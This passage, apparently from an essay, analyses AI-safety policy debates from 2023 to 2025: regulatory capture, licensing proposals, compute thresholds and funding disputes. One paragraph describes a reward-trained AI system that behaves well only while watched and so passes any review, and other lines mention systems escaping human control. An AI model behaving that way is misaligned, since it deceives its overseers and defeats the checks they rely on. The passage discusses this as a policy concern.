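Organisations kept the two concerns apart less carefully than Mowshowitz or Patel did. Soon after the extinction statement, the group behind it published a list of measures that it thought governments could adopt already. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* has three main items:

- **Legal liability.** Developers should be liable for harm their systems cause. The Center thought this could help to redress harms from misinformation and algorithmic bias, and would also push companies to take safety seriously from the start.
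- **Scrutiny of development.** Regulators should look at training data and design choices as well as finished products. This would help against bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. It might also prevent systems from learning the wrong goals, and slow down research on making AI more capable.
- **Human oversight.** A person should be able to override an automated decision. The Center expected this to limit bias and the spread of false information, and to help people shut down hazardous systems.

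The Center took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the third from the European Union's proposed AI Act. It said that safety researchers and people working on fairness and ethics wanted much of the same from regulators, and that agreement between them would help get proposals adopted. It also promised its own recommendations on more capable future systems.

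Mowshowitz reprinted the list but was disappointed, because he thought it lacked the measures most useful against extinction and focused more on "mundane harms". In the same issue he quoted Robin Hanson, who had heard about regulatory efforts behind the scenes and was sure that extinction and mass job loss would get less than 20% of the attention. Mowshowitz was still willing to accept rules that did some good, but he warned that a coalition formed for one goal may or may not help you achieve the goal you mainly care about.

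Other AI safety publications besides the Center's list also discussed disinformation. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 7* had opened with AI-generated disinformation, after a fake photo of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly sent the stock market down. The Future of Life Institute listed disinformation, non-consensual pornography and privacy violations among the harmful uses of models like GPT-4.

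None of the Center's three proposals requires a developer to delete opinions, and letting a person override an automated decision hardly affects speech. Liability for misinformation does affect it, because a developer that can be sued whenever its model produces a false statement has good reason to keep the model off any subject where the facts are disputed. A court or regulator would also have to decide what counted as false. Andreessen offered no example of this kind, though there was one in a document from the Center, which had just organised the extinction statement.

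Casper, a computer scientist, had gone further than the Center. He accepted Christiano's warning about inoffensive chatbots but thought that work on extinction should be closely tied to work on present-day problems, including bias and the misuse of image generators. One of his reasons was that laws and bureaucracy built for those problems might later provide "filters and obstacles to the deployment of risky systems". He was treating a slippery slope like Andreessen's as a strategy, though his ran in the other direction, from social harms towards catastrophe.

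Casper also wanted allies. He expected safety researchers to cause far more backlash by ignoring near-term harms than companies would by overdoing politeness. Andreessen's essay is at least one large piece of evidence against that prediction. A commenter had already given the opposite advice, telling people worried about extinction to keep their distance from those AI builders saw as "annoying scolds and culture warriors".

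### Six measures compared

Supporters' motives don't determine whether a measure restricts speech, so it helps to look at particular measures. Two terms need explaining first. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights.

| Measure | Does it limit speech? | Whose? | On what ground? |
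|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to write slurs | Yes | Users who want the words | The words are offensive |
| Refusing instructions for making a pathogen | Yes | Users, including honest biologists | Someone could use the answer to kill many people |
| Securing model weights against theft | No | Nobody's | A thief could run the model without safeguards |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Not by itself | Nobody's, until someone acts on the results | Developers need to know what the model can do |
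| Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model | No | Nobody's | People need to know what the model is aiming at |
| Restricting open-weight release | Yes, mostly indirectly | Developers who want to publish, and people who would run the model | Users could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the model |

Refusing to write slurs is plainly content moderation. Refusing to give instructions for making a pathogen is too, because the company is blocking an answer for its content. A safety advocate who denies this is stretching the distinction between safety and content moderation too far.

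But the reason for blocking the pathogen instructions is very different. A rule against misinformation targets claims because they are false, whereas instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous only if they are correct. Nobody has to judge whether the answer is fair or decent, and the danger doesn't depend on the user's politics. Blocking the instructions can still hinder legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher may need to ask many of the same questions as a terrorist. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its beneficial ones.

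The distinction between speech and capability is easiest to defend for security, testing and interpretability. Securing a model against theft doesn't silence anyone. Testing can lead to restrictions, but it can also expose political ones. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* notes that early work on language models concentrated on racial and gender bias, and that later studies found models biased against conservatives. Interpretability research might one day help a censor find and weaken what a model has learned about a subject, but it might also help outsiders detect such changes.

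These measures also deal with a problem that content moderators don't have. A moderator can tell whether a post breaks the rules by reading it, but someone who has trained an AI system with rewards can watch it behave well and still not know what it is trying to do. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this "the assurance problem" and compares the training to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. A system that has learned to behave well only while people are watching would pass any review of its language.

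Open weights are the hardest case. The usual safety argument is about capability, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing. But users can also remove a company's political restrictions this way. A law that stopped open release because of bioweapons would therefore limit them to the opinions the remaining companies allowed, even if no official mentioned opinions.

There is also pressure to move from refusals to limits on open release. Belrose pointed out that bad actors can always use open-source models. If an open model is just as capable, a public chatbot's refusal does little to stop a determined terrorist, and anyone who takes the threat seriously has a reason to restrict the open model too. *Mapping AI Policy* makes the more general point that decentralising AI may make rules harder to enforce. In 2023, some of the pressure came from concerns other than mass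 casualties. When Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about LLaMA, the risks they named were fraud, privacy intrusions and cybercrime.

### One model in two versions

Suppose an AI company releases a model in two versions. The public version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for the other, which has fewer.

The two versions have the same capabilities because they share an underlying model, but they differ in what they will help with and for whom. In that respect, the public version's safeguards are a kind of content moderation. Even if they are called a capability measure, some users' questions still go unanswered.

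Yet the existence of the restricted version suggests that the company doesn't object to the answers themselves. A social media company that bans slurs usually bans them for everyone. Releasing two versions is more like issuing permits to handle dangerous samples in a laboratory, where access depends on the applicants' work and the precautions around it rather than on their opinions.

The arrangement would still give the company considerable power, because the company would choose which subjects need special access and which organisations qualify. Independent researchers might find it harder to apply. The same technology would also let the company restrict questions about elections. But as long as it restricts only subjects where a correct answer could help someone do serious physical or digital damage, it isn't sorting its users by their opinions.

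### How the slippery slope fares

Andreessen's slippery slope starts with a framework for blocking the worst speech, but companies can adopt RLHF without one. A company whose chatbot insults its customers will lose them, so it has a commercial reason to use RLHF even if nobody there has ever thought about extinction. Christiano and others worried about catastrophe helped create the method, and they bear some responsibility for its uses. But ending catastrophic-risk work now would leave companies and governments just as able to suppress opinions.

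How easily a restriction spreads also depends on the reason for it. Experts can judge whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, a test that doesn't apply to an opinion about immigration. A rule that covers only instructions that pass this test is fairly hard to stretch to politics, though a determined government might write a new rule. "Harm" and "misinformation" have no such limit, so the Center for AI Safety's list gives Andreessen better evidence than a refusal to help with bioweapons does.

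Andreessen would keep a few restrictions on speech, so his own position depends on some limits holding. Jacobs answered him with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, meaning that the possibility of abusing something is no argument against using it properly. Without that principle, Jacobs wrote, "we could have no laws at all".

Andreessen's warning still holds when safety groups adopt the language of social harm to win allies, and when they ask for limits on open-weight models. The limits deserve the closer scrutiny of the two, because open weights let users who dislike a company's restrictions do without that company.

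## What safety researchers said about licensing in 2023

Safety researchers often answered the capture charge by saying that many of them opposed licensing that favoured incumbents. That reply is almost certain to be true, because hardly anyone argues for licensing on the grounds that it favours incumbents. Even OpenAI employees signed a warning against licensing that favours them. It is more useful to look at which licences people proposed in 2023, who would have needed one, and which researchers supported the proposals.

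### Altman's offer

Sam Altman made the best-known proposal at the Senate hearing on 16 May. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, that could train and deploy large language models. He also agreed with Senator Graham that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence (Tech Policy Press transcript).

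Six days later, Altman and two of his co-founders wrote in an OpenAI post on governing superintelligence that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

The exemption depended on a model's capabilities, regardless of the company's size. A small startup that adapted a modest model for dentists would not need a licence, but one that found a way to overtake OpenAI probably would. OpenAI was offering to exempt its customers and companies well behind it. That had some value, since most startups belong to one of those groups. But Andreessen's "cartel" would consist of the companies that build the most capable models, and the exemption does little for anyone trying to join them.

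Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and, with three other technology executives, urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed the importance of not letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI. He may never have counted on a licence to protect OpenAI, or he may no longer have needed that protection. Either way, researchers who supported licensing in 2023 could not rely on OpenAI to keep supporting it.

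### How a licence keeps competitors out

A licence adds to a company's fixed costs, which are the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose testing, legal advice and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on the licence, but a startup with $40 million would spend half.

Waiting for a licence also costs money. A startup spending $5 million a month would use up $30 million during a six-month review, before it had sold anything, while its established competitor went on selling last year's model. The problem gets worse if nobody has agreed on what counts as safe, because the regulator then has to use its own judgement, and many of the people best able to advise it work for companies that already hold licences.

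Licensing can help other small companies, though. Many of them build products on someone else's model, and they don't have to test it themselves if the developer has tested it seriously. Licensing hurts the companies that want to train a competing model.

### Russell's restaurants

The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) called the licensing of providers a "prerequisite for effective regulation". He also wanted a new agency and a register of hardware, software and possibly of large training runs. He thought licences need not be much of a burden, and pointed out that around 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year, though each needs about ten permits and government-mandated training for every employee.

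A restaurant inspector knows what a dirty kitchen looks like, but Russell told the same senators that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten human existence. An applicant for an AI licence would therefore find it much harder than a restaurant owner to know what to prepare. Russell also proposed no exemption for small providers.

But his rules, applied strictly, would have removed OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, from sale. He put the burden of proof on the provider, and if a company couldn't show that its system met the criteria, "so be it". He said that systems that help people develop biological weapons, or that defame real people, could not be allowed to remain on the market. His examples of defamation came from ChatGPT, which had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery.

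The defamation rule is also relevant to the censorship charge, because it would put a condition about speech on the right to sell a model. Defamation is already unlawful, so this is some way from policing opinions, but withdrawing a whole product is a much heavier penalty than damages. Russell was wary of the methods used on social media, and for disinformation he preferred independent ratings of news sources to content moderation by the platforms.

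Near the end of his testimony, he described what he considered a more robust solution, in which computer chips would run only software that came with a mathematical proof of safety. He liked the idea partly because it would avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". In his interim version, however, chips would check only for a digital signature from an authorised software producer. Somebody would have to decide who was authorised, and a company left off the list could not run its programs at all, which could be a far higher barrier to entry than ten permits.

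### Who wrote the case for licensing frontier models

The most detailed case for licensing also came out in July. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for frontier models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that might be able to cause severe harm to public safety.

The list of authors lends some support to Andreessen's suspicion. Eight of the 24 list an affiliation with a company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and policy institutes. Two of the three people credited with the largest part in the writing, research and organising worked at OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers endorsed none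 of them.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 would create excessive burdens. They considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. A company might need a licence to release such a model widely, as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. It might also need a licence to train the model, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues compared the training licence to the special certificate an experimental aircraft needs before a test flight.

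They also described the capture problem quite clearly. They wrote that a licensing regime could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that designers of regulation should "actively" combat its tendency to strengthen incumbents. They worried that regulators who lacked expertise would depend on the industry for it, and that the resulting rules would lean towards the industry's interests. (The affiliations of their own authors illustrate the point rather well.)

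Their suggested remedies included subsidies to help small organisations comply, government powers against abuse of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. They also wanted detailed advice from universities and civil society before any government began implementing the proposals.

The paper's warning is still weaker than opposition to licensing, because it appears in a proposal for licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for licences in May, and in July his employees helped to write this paper, the fullest argument for them. Its remedies were too vague for a startup to know what it would pay. But the paper contains neither a grandfather clause nor stricter duties for newcomers, which are Yandle's clearest signs of a bootlegger's rule, and OpenAI's next frontier model would also have needed a licence.

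Anderljung and colleagues saw two risks that come closer to Andreessen's charge of censorship. They wrote that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict frontier models, and that regulators might stretch the definition of a dangerous capability over time. Their examples of dangerous capabilities already included highly persuasive personalised disinformation. A regulator acting on that example would have to judge what a model was persuading people to believe.

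### The academics' consensus

More academics came out in support of licensing in October. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as those that could escape human control. The paper first appeared that month under a slightly different title, and the quotation comes from the version *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher then at Cambridge.

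Some safety researchers also proposed letting governments halt AI development in response to worrying capabilities. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones, and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits.

Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from "undue bureaucratic hurdles". They wanted the closest scrutiny for a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. They didn't discuss how that scrutiny would affect a newcomer that wanted to build such a system.

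Most of the signers worked at universities, and three disclosed roles as founders or presidents of smaller technology companies. Two others had ties to Google DeepMind, one as an adviser and one as a researcher who joined after the manuscript was finished. A professor with a startup has no obvious reason to want rules that protect Google from competition, so the simple "bootlegger" explanation, that people back regulation because they profit from it, fits these signers poorly. They could still have been "Baptists", who back it out of moral conviction.

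### Marcus's fear of capture

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, testified beside Altman in May. He told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and asked them to give independent scientists access to models before release. In June, he wrote in *Two models of AI oversight* that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, which he described as governments making rules that entrench incumbents while doing too little for humanity. He had felt uneasy when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and reports barely mentioned any scientists.

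He is probably the best example of someone who worried about both AI and regulatory capture. Yet he wanted stronger rules than Altman did. He said that, at a minimum, governments should have to approve any AI before companies deploy it at large scale, which amounts to licensing, and the developer should have to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. He also wanted independent audits after release and strong liability laws.

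His threshold would burden newcomers less than Altman's, because it depends on how widely a company deploys a system. A startup could train a very capable model and test it on a small scale before needing approval. But his demand that AI systems use copyrighted material only from owners who had opted in might put newcomers at a disadvantage, because companies with the most money can buy the most permissions.

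Marcus had watched Altman from three feet away and thought he was at least partly sincere about regulation. He added that Altman's sincerity didn't matter, only the rules governments would write. That is also a good answer to Andreessen's attack on motives, since an executive's motives don't determine whether the rule he asks for is useful or anticompetitive.

### A moratorium is different from a moat

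Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a moratorium on large training runs instead of licences, because he thought nobody should be building these systems. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for the moratorium to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted to shut down the large clusters of chips and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He was willing to see countries enforce the moratorium by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

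Investors call whatever protects a profitable company from competitors its moat. A licence can be a moat because it lets its holder do something that others may not. Yudkowsky's moratorium would have barred OpenAI, like any startup, from training a larger model. The company furthest ahead had the most growth to lose, so it would have been very strange for anyone seeking to profit from regulation to want a moratorium.

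The proposal to shut down large clusters and keep lowering a ceiling on computing power could still have protected incumbents by accident, as the closure of federal forests had helped Weyerhaeuser. If the ceiling fell below the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-4, nobody could lawfully build another GPT-4 in the same way, and OpenAI would have a model its competitors couldn't copy. Shutting down the large clusters would reduce that advantage, because OpenAI would struggle to serve many customers without them. The Future of Life Institute's request that March for a pause of at least six months would not have reduced it, because companies could have kept selling existing models, but the pause was too short to protect anyone for long.

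Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had a different reason for wanting rules that bound everyone. At *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Brookings Institution panel in September 2023 with the same title as the July paper, he argued that AI companies would like to take more care, but that a company that did so would fall behind careless competitors. He wanted shared standards and a "referee", and thought American influence over the supply of AI chips gave the government a practical way to enforce the standards.

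Hendrycks's argument is difficult for anyone who wants both safety and open competition, because economists usually count more competitors as a benefit, while on his account each one may also add to the danger. If competition makes companies cut corners, a rule that left only three competitors might look like an improvement, though Hendrycks didn't say so. Standards that apply to everyone could reduce the pressure to cut corners without reducing the number of companies.

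### Researchers who opposed restrictions

Some people who worked on alignment opposed strong restrictions. Several of them took part in a September 2023 EA Forum debate about pausing AI.

Nora Belrose, who had criticised training chatbots to be harmless, wrote "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" for the debate. She expected a pause to push work into illegal laboratories and into countries that hadn't joined, where developers would care less about safety. She thought governments would have to approve safety research too, which would probably cause delays like those in medicine. She also thought companies would exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by training a model that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She argued that alignment researchers needed advanced models to study, and that earlier work without them had led the field into dead ends.

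Most of these arguments against a pause are not about incumbents. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, took a position much closer to safety advocates' reply to Andreessen. He considered the concentration of power, in the hands of dictators or corporations, to be the biggest threat from AI. He would support rules that helped small laboratories catch up with large ones, and oppose rules that concentrated AI in a few supposedly safer companies.

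Matthew Barnett opposed a pause, arguing that a temporary one could easily become indefinite, but he was willing to consider a licensing system. David Manheim wanted an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, which would approve small systems quickly and examine frontier models carefully. The FDA's record only partly supports this proposal, because its approvals cost so much that often only large drug companies can afford them.

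Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists outside the AI safety field, wrote in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that as training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive powers to find unlicensed models. Limiting development to a few companies would also mean that a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. They preferred to strengthen the defences attackers would face, whichever model the attackers used. Their argument agrees with Andreessen's about the effect of licences but does not depend on his view of anyone's motives.

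### Registration, audits and liability

Others wanted to start with something lighter than licensing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, co-wrote the July paper and listed OpenAI as an affiliation on it. She told the Brookings Institution panel that she expected licensing to become necessary, but didn't think governments should adopt it immediately. She proposed starting with a national register of the largest models. Developers would tell the government what data and tests they had used and what they knew about their models' capabilities, and nobody could buy or sell access to an unregistered frontier model.

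Registering is much less burdensome than passing a safety review. But Hadfield suggested that a developer could lose its registration for making a model available to certain users or countries. Because the government could remove a company from the register, registration would work much like a licence, except that a newcomer could start operating before it had to argue its case.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told the same panel that some of the licensing proposals were among the most sweeping ever made. He said that there were already 434 federal agencies and that many were dealing with AI. Still, he was "all right with certain types of registration". Congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, was less sure that the government would learn much from registration, because everyone already knew the few companies that could train such models.

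Audits give outsiders a chance to find what a company has missed. Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to have access to a model's inner workings from the start of development. But audits are another fixed cost, and a mandatory audit can become a licence if failing it keeps the model off the market. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. They reported a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that the leading laboratories should have outside audits of their models. The experts were judging good practice at laboratories, not whether a government should license them.

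Liability applies after harm has happened, so a company needs nobody's permission to start, and a careful one may never pay anything beyond its insurance. This usually makes liability the easiest of these measures on newcomers, but it deters small companies less than it should. A startup with $5 million in the bank cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so most of the risk falls on other people. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers could then keep a startup from operating by refusing to cover it. A court also cannot compensate anyone for extinction. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted liability alongside safety cases and testing.

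### The arithmetic of 10^26

How any of these rules would affect startups depends on how much training computation triggers them. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations (FLOP) as an example threshold, and President Biden used the same number in his executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above the threshold and share their safety test results, but not to get permission for the runs.

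A rough calculation shows what a run of that size would cost:

1. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, has an advertised peak of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a long run achieves 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
2. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
3. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this is about 69 million chip-hours.
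4. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

Lieu told the Brookings panel that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 chips. That many H100s would take 116 days to reach the threshold. The cost estimate is approximate, since doubling the rent or halving the useful speed would double it. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had crossed the threshold. The companies likely to cross it soon were OpenAI, Google and a handful of others that could spend more than $100 million on a single training run. A startup adapting an open model was far below it. The rule therefore burdened incumbents and their richest challengers, and it required them only to provide information. Anderljung and colleagues considered this an advantage of basing the threshold on computation, because a developer that can pay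 for that much computation can probably also pay to comply.

A fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If both trends held for three years, the $140 million run would cost about $51 million by late 2026. A developer could also match its capabilities with about 6 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of roughly $3 million.

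President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 1047 had already borrowed its threshold. Outside estimates put Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, above that threshold. The same threshold would probably cover the new flagship models of all the leading American laboratories today, but it would miss a smaller, more efficient model as capable as the ones that worried people in 2023.

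Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. That would help with safety, but it would make capture more likely. A $14 million licence, for example, would have added 10% to the cost of a training run at the 2023 threshold. If the threshold then fell as fast as algorithms improved, by late 2026 the licence would cost more than four times as much as a run at the threshold. A university laboratory or small startup might be able to afford the training run but not the licence.

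The promise to exempt small developers gets harder to keep every year. A regulator can leave the threshold where it is and miss dangerous models, or lower it and regulate the small developers it promised to exempt. Raising the threshold would protect startups for longer, but only if the capabilities that become cheap turn out to be safe. None of the 2023 proposals solved this problem.

### Who opposed what

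The positions vary too much for a simple vote, but their dates and details are clear enough to compare.

| Date in 2023 | Who | On licensing | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Yudkowsky | Wanted something else | An indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exceptions |
| May | Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Licences above a capability threshold, none below it |
| June | Marcus | In favour, in effect | Approval before large-scale deployment, outside audits and liability |
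| June | Narayanan and Kapoor, outside the field | Opposed | Stronger defences against misuse |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | In favour, with conditions | Licences for the highest-risk models if other rules are inadequate |
| July | Russell | In favour | Licensed providers, a register and a new agency |
| September | Hadfield | In favour, but later | Registration of the largest models first |
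| September | Hendrycks | Wanted something else | Shared standards and control through the chip supply |
| September | Thierer, outside the field | Opposed | Existing agencies, voluntary standards and some registration |
| September | Belrose | Opposed a pause | Continued access to advanced models for alignment research |
| September | Pope | Opposed rules that concentrate AI | Rules that help small laboratories catch up |
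| September | Barnett | Open to it | No indefinite pause |
| September | Manheim | In favour | An agency like the FDA, with a fast track for small systems |
| October | Bengio and colleagues | In favour, for future systems | Readiness to license, safety cases, audits and liability |

In 2023, the most prominent academics, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, supported licences or wanted governments to be ready to issue them, as did most of the policy researchers covered here. Among the alignment researchers, only Pope clearly opposed restrictions because they would strengthen the largest companies. It is therefore misleading to say that many safety researchers opposed licensing that year. Others may have agreed with Pope, since the researchers covered here are mostly people prominent enough to testify or publish, and nobody seems to have polled the field on this question.

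Many supporters of licensing distrusted the established AI companies and wanted to spare small developers, and several said so months before Andreessen published his manifesto in October. Yudkowsky never asked for a rule that would let OpenAI continue while others stopped.

Andreessen was right that sincere reformers and a leading company were asking for the same kind of rule. Whether that rule would have hurt startups depended mostly on the training compute threshold, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have affected very few of them in 2023. Safety researchers who supported licensing could have given a better reply than claiming to oppose it, by saying where they wanted the threshold and what they would do when training became cheap enough for startups to reach it.

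## The argument over motives, autumn 2023

By October 2023, critics were asking who paid the people recommending licences for AI. Andreessen had written in June that safety experts were "paid to be doomers", but hadn't traced any of the money. In October a reporter traced much of it, and two famous computer scientists accused leading AI companies of using the fear of extinction to avoid competition.

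### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

On 13 October, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It described the influence of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in government and at think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

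Open Philanthropy also gave money to organisations that advised Congress. The RAND Corporation, a large think tank, received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million since 2019. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million a few months before it organised the extinction statement.

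The grant-maker had ties to AI companies as well. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of its senior officials, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Nobody quoted in the article disputed these facts. The critics in Bordelon's article drew two further conclusions from them, for which he gave weaker evidence. One was that the fellows were steering Congress towards licensing. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", but Bordelon identified no provision that a fellow had written. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and another senator's fellow mostly worked on biotechnology. The best evidence of a push for licences was a detailed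 proposal that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients of one email to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final, and that its funders did not influence its analysis.

The other conclusion was that the money served OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That claim went too far, since a foundation with ties to AI companies is not the AI industry. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a better argument that did not depend on anyone's motives. She said only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies.

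Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called it "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees "are motivated by pecuniary interests". He said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and give startups an advantage, because startups build less dangerous systems. This was true of startups well behind the frontier, but Raji was right about those trying to reach it.

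Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Later evidence from inside the safety movement mostly supports Zwetsloot. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* was written by someone who cared about extinction risk and was not very excited about Horizon. The writer thought that Horizon deliberately mixed people who shared that concern with people who just wanted good technology policy, and believed that some fellows were actively working against the cause. Others replied that they had met a minority of fellows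 who didn't fit this description.

Four days after Politico's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" describes Alstott's email better than it describes the fellowship, since Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. But visitors to a senator's office might not know who was funding the young expert they met there, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the House's independent ethics office, was right to ask for full disclosure.

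The charge persisted after the initial news coverage. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* put the movement's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and quoted a critic who called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* brought up Horizon's first grant again during a dispute over chip exports.

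### Ng and LeCun accuse the companies

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, had taught Sam Altman machine learning at Stanford. On 25 October he published a letter titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in his newsletter, The Batch. He had asked people worried about extinction how AI might cause it, and found their answers vague. He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove this, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens.

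In this letter, Ng did not doubt that many of the people worried about AI were sincere, but he thought others had a financial incentive to spread fear. Individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise money, and legislators could attract campaign contributions. He added that some lobbyists for large companies wanted governments to require licences for large models, and that some of those companies would prefer not to compete with open source.

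He was blunter in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* a few days later. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he said that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open source. It is plausible that these companies exploited the fear, but not that they created it, because MIRI had been working on "Friendly AI" since 2001, before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed.

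Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, named names. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On Sunday 29 October, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told him on X that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". Tegmark added that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", in posts that DailyAI reproduced. He accused the three of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were giving them ammunition. (David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, would bring a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025.)

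It was Tegmark, the safety advocate, who brought up lobbying in this exchange. His remark suggested that readers should discount LeCun's views because he worked for Meta. LeCun replied by accusing the other side of lobbying.

The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* also lists Stuart Russell among LeCun's targets. LeCun considered Russell, Hinton and Bengio exceptions among academics, who mostly supported open research. He predicted that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

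### The replies

Hinton replied to Ng on 31 October. He wrote that Ng was claiming that the idea of extinction by AI was "a big-tech conspiracy", and he offered one "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

Giving up a job at Google is good evidence that Hinton meant what he said, which makes him a Baptist in Yandle's terms. It doesn't answer Ng's charge, because Ng was accusing companies, the bootleggers, and had already allowed that many of the worried were sincere. LeCun made this point the same day, when he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open models.

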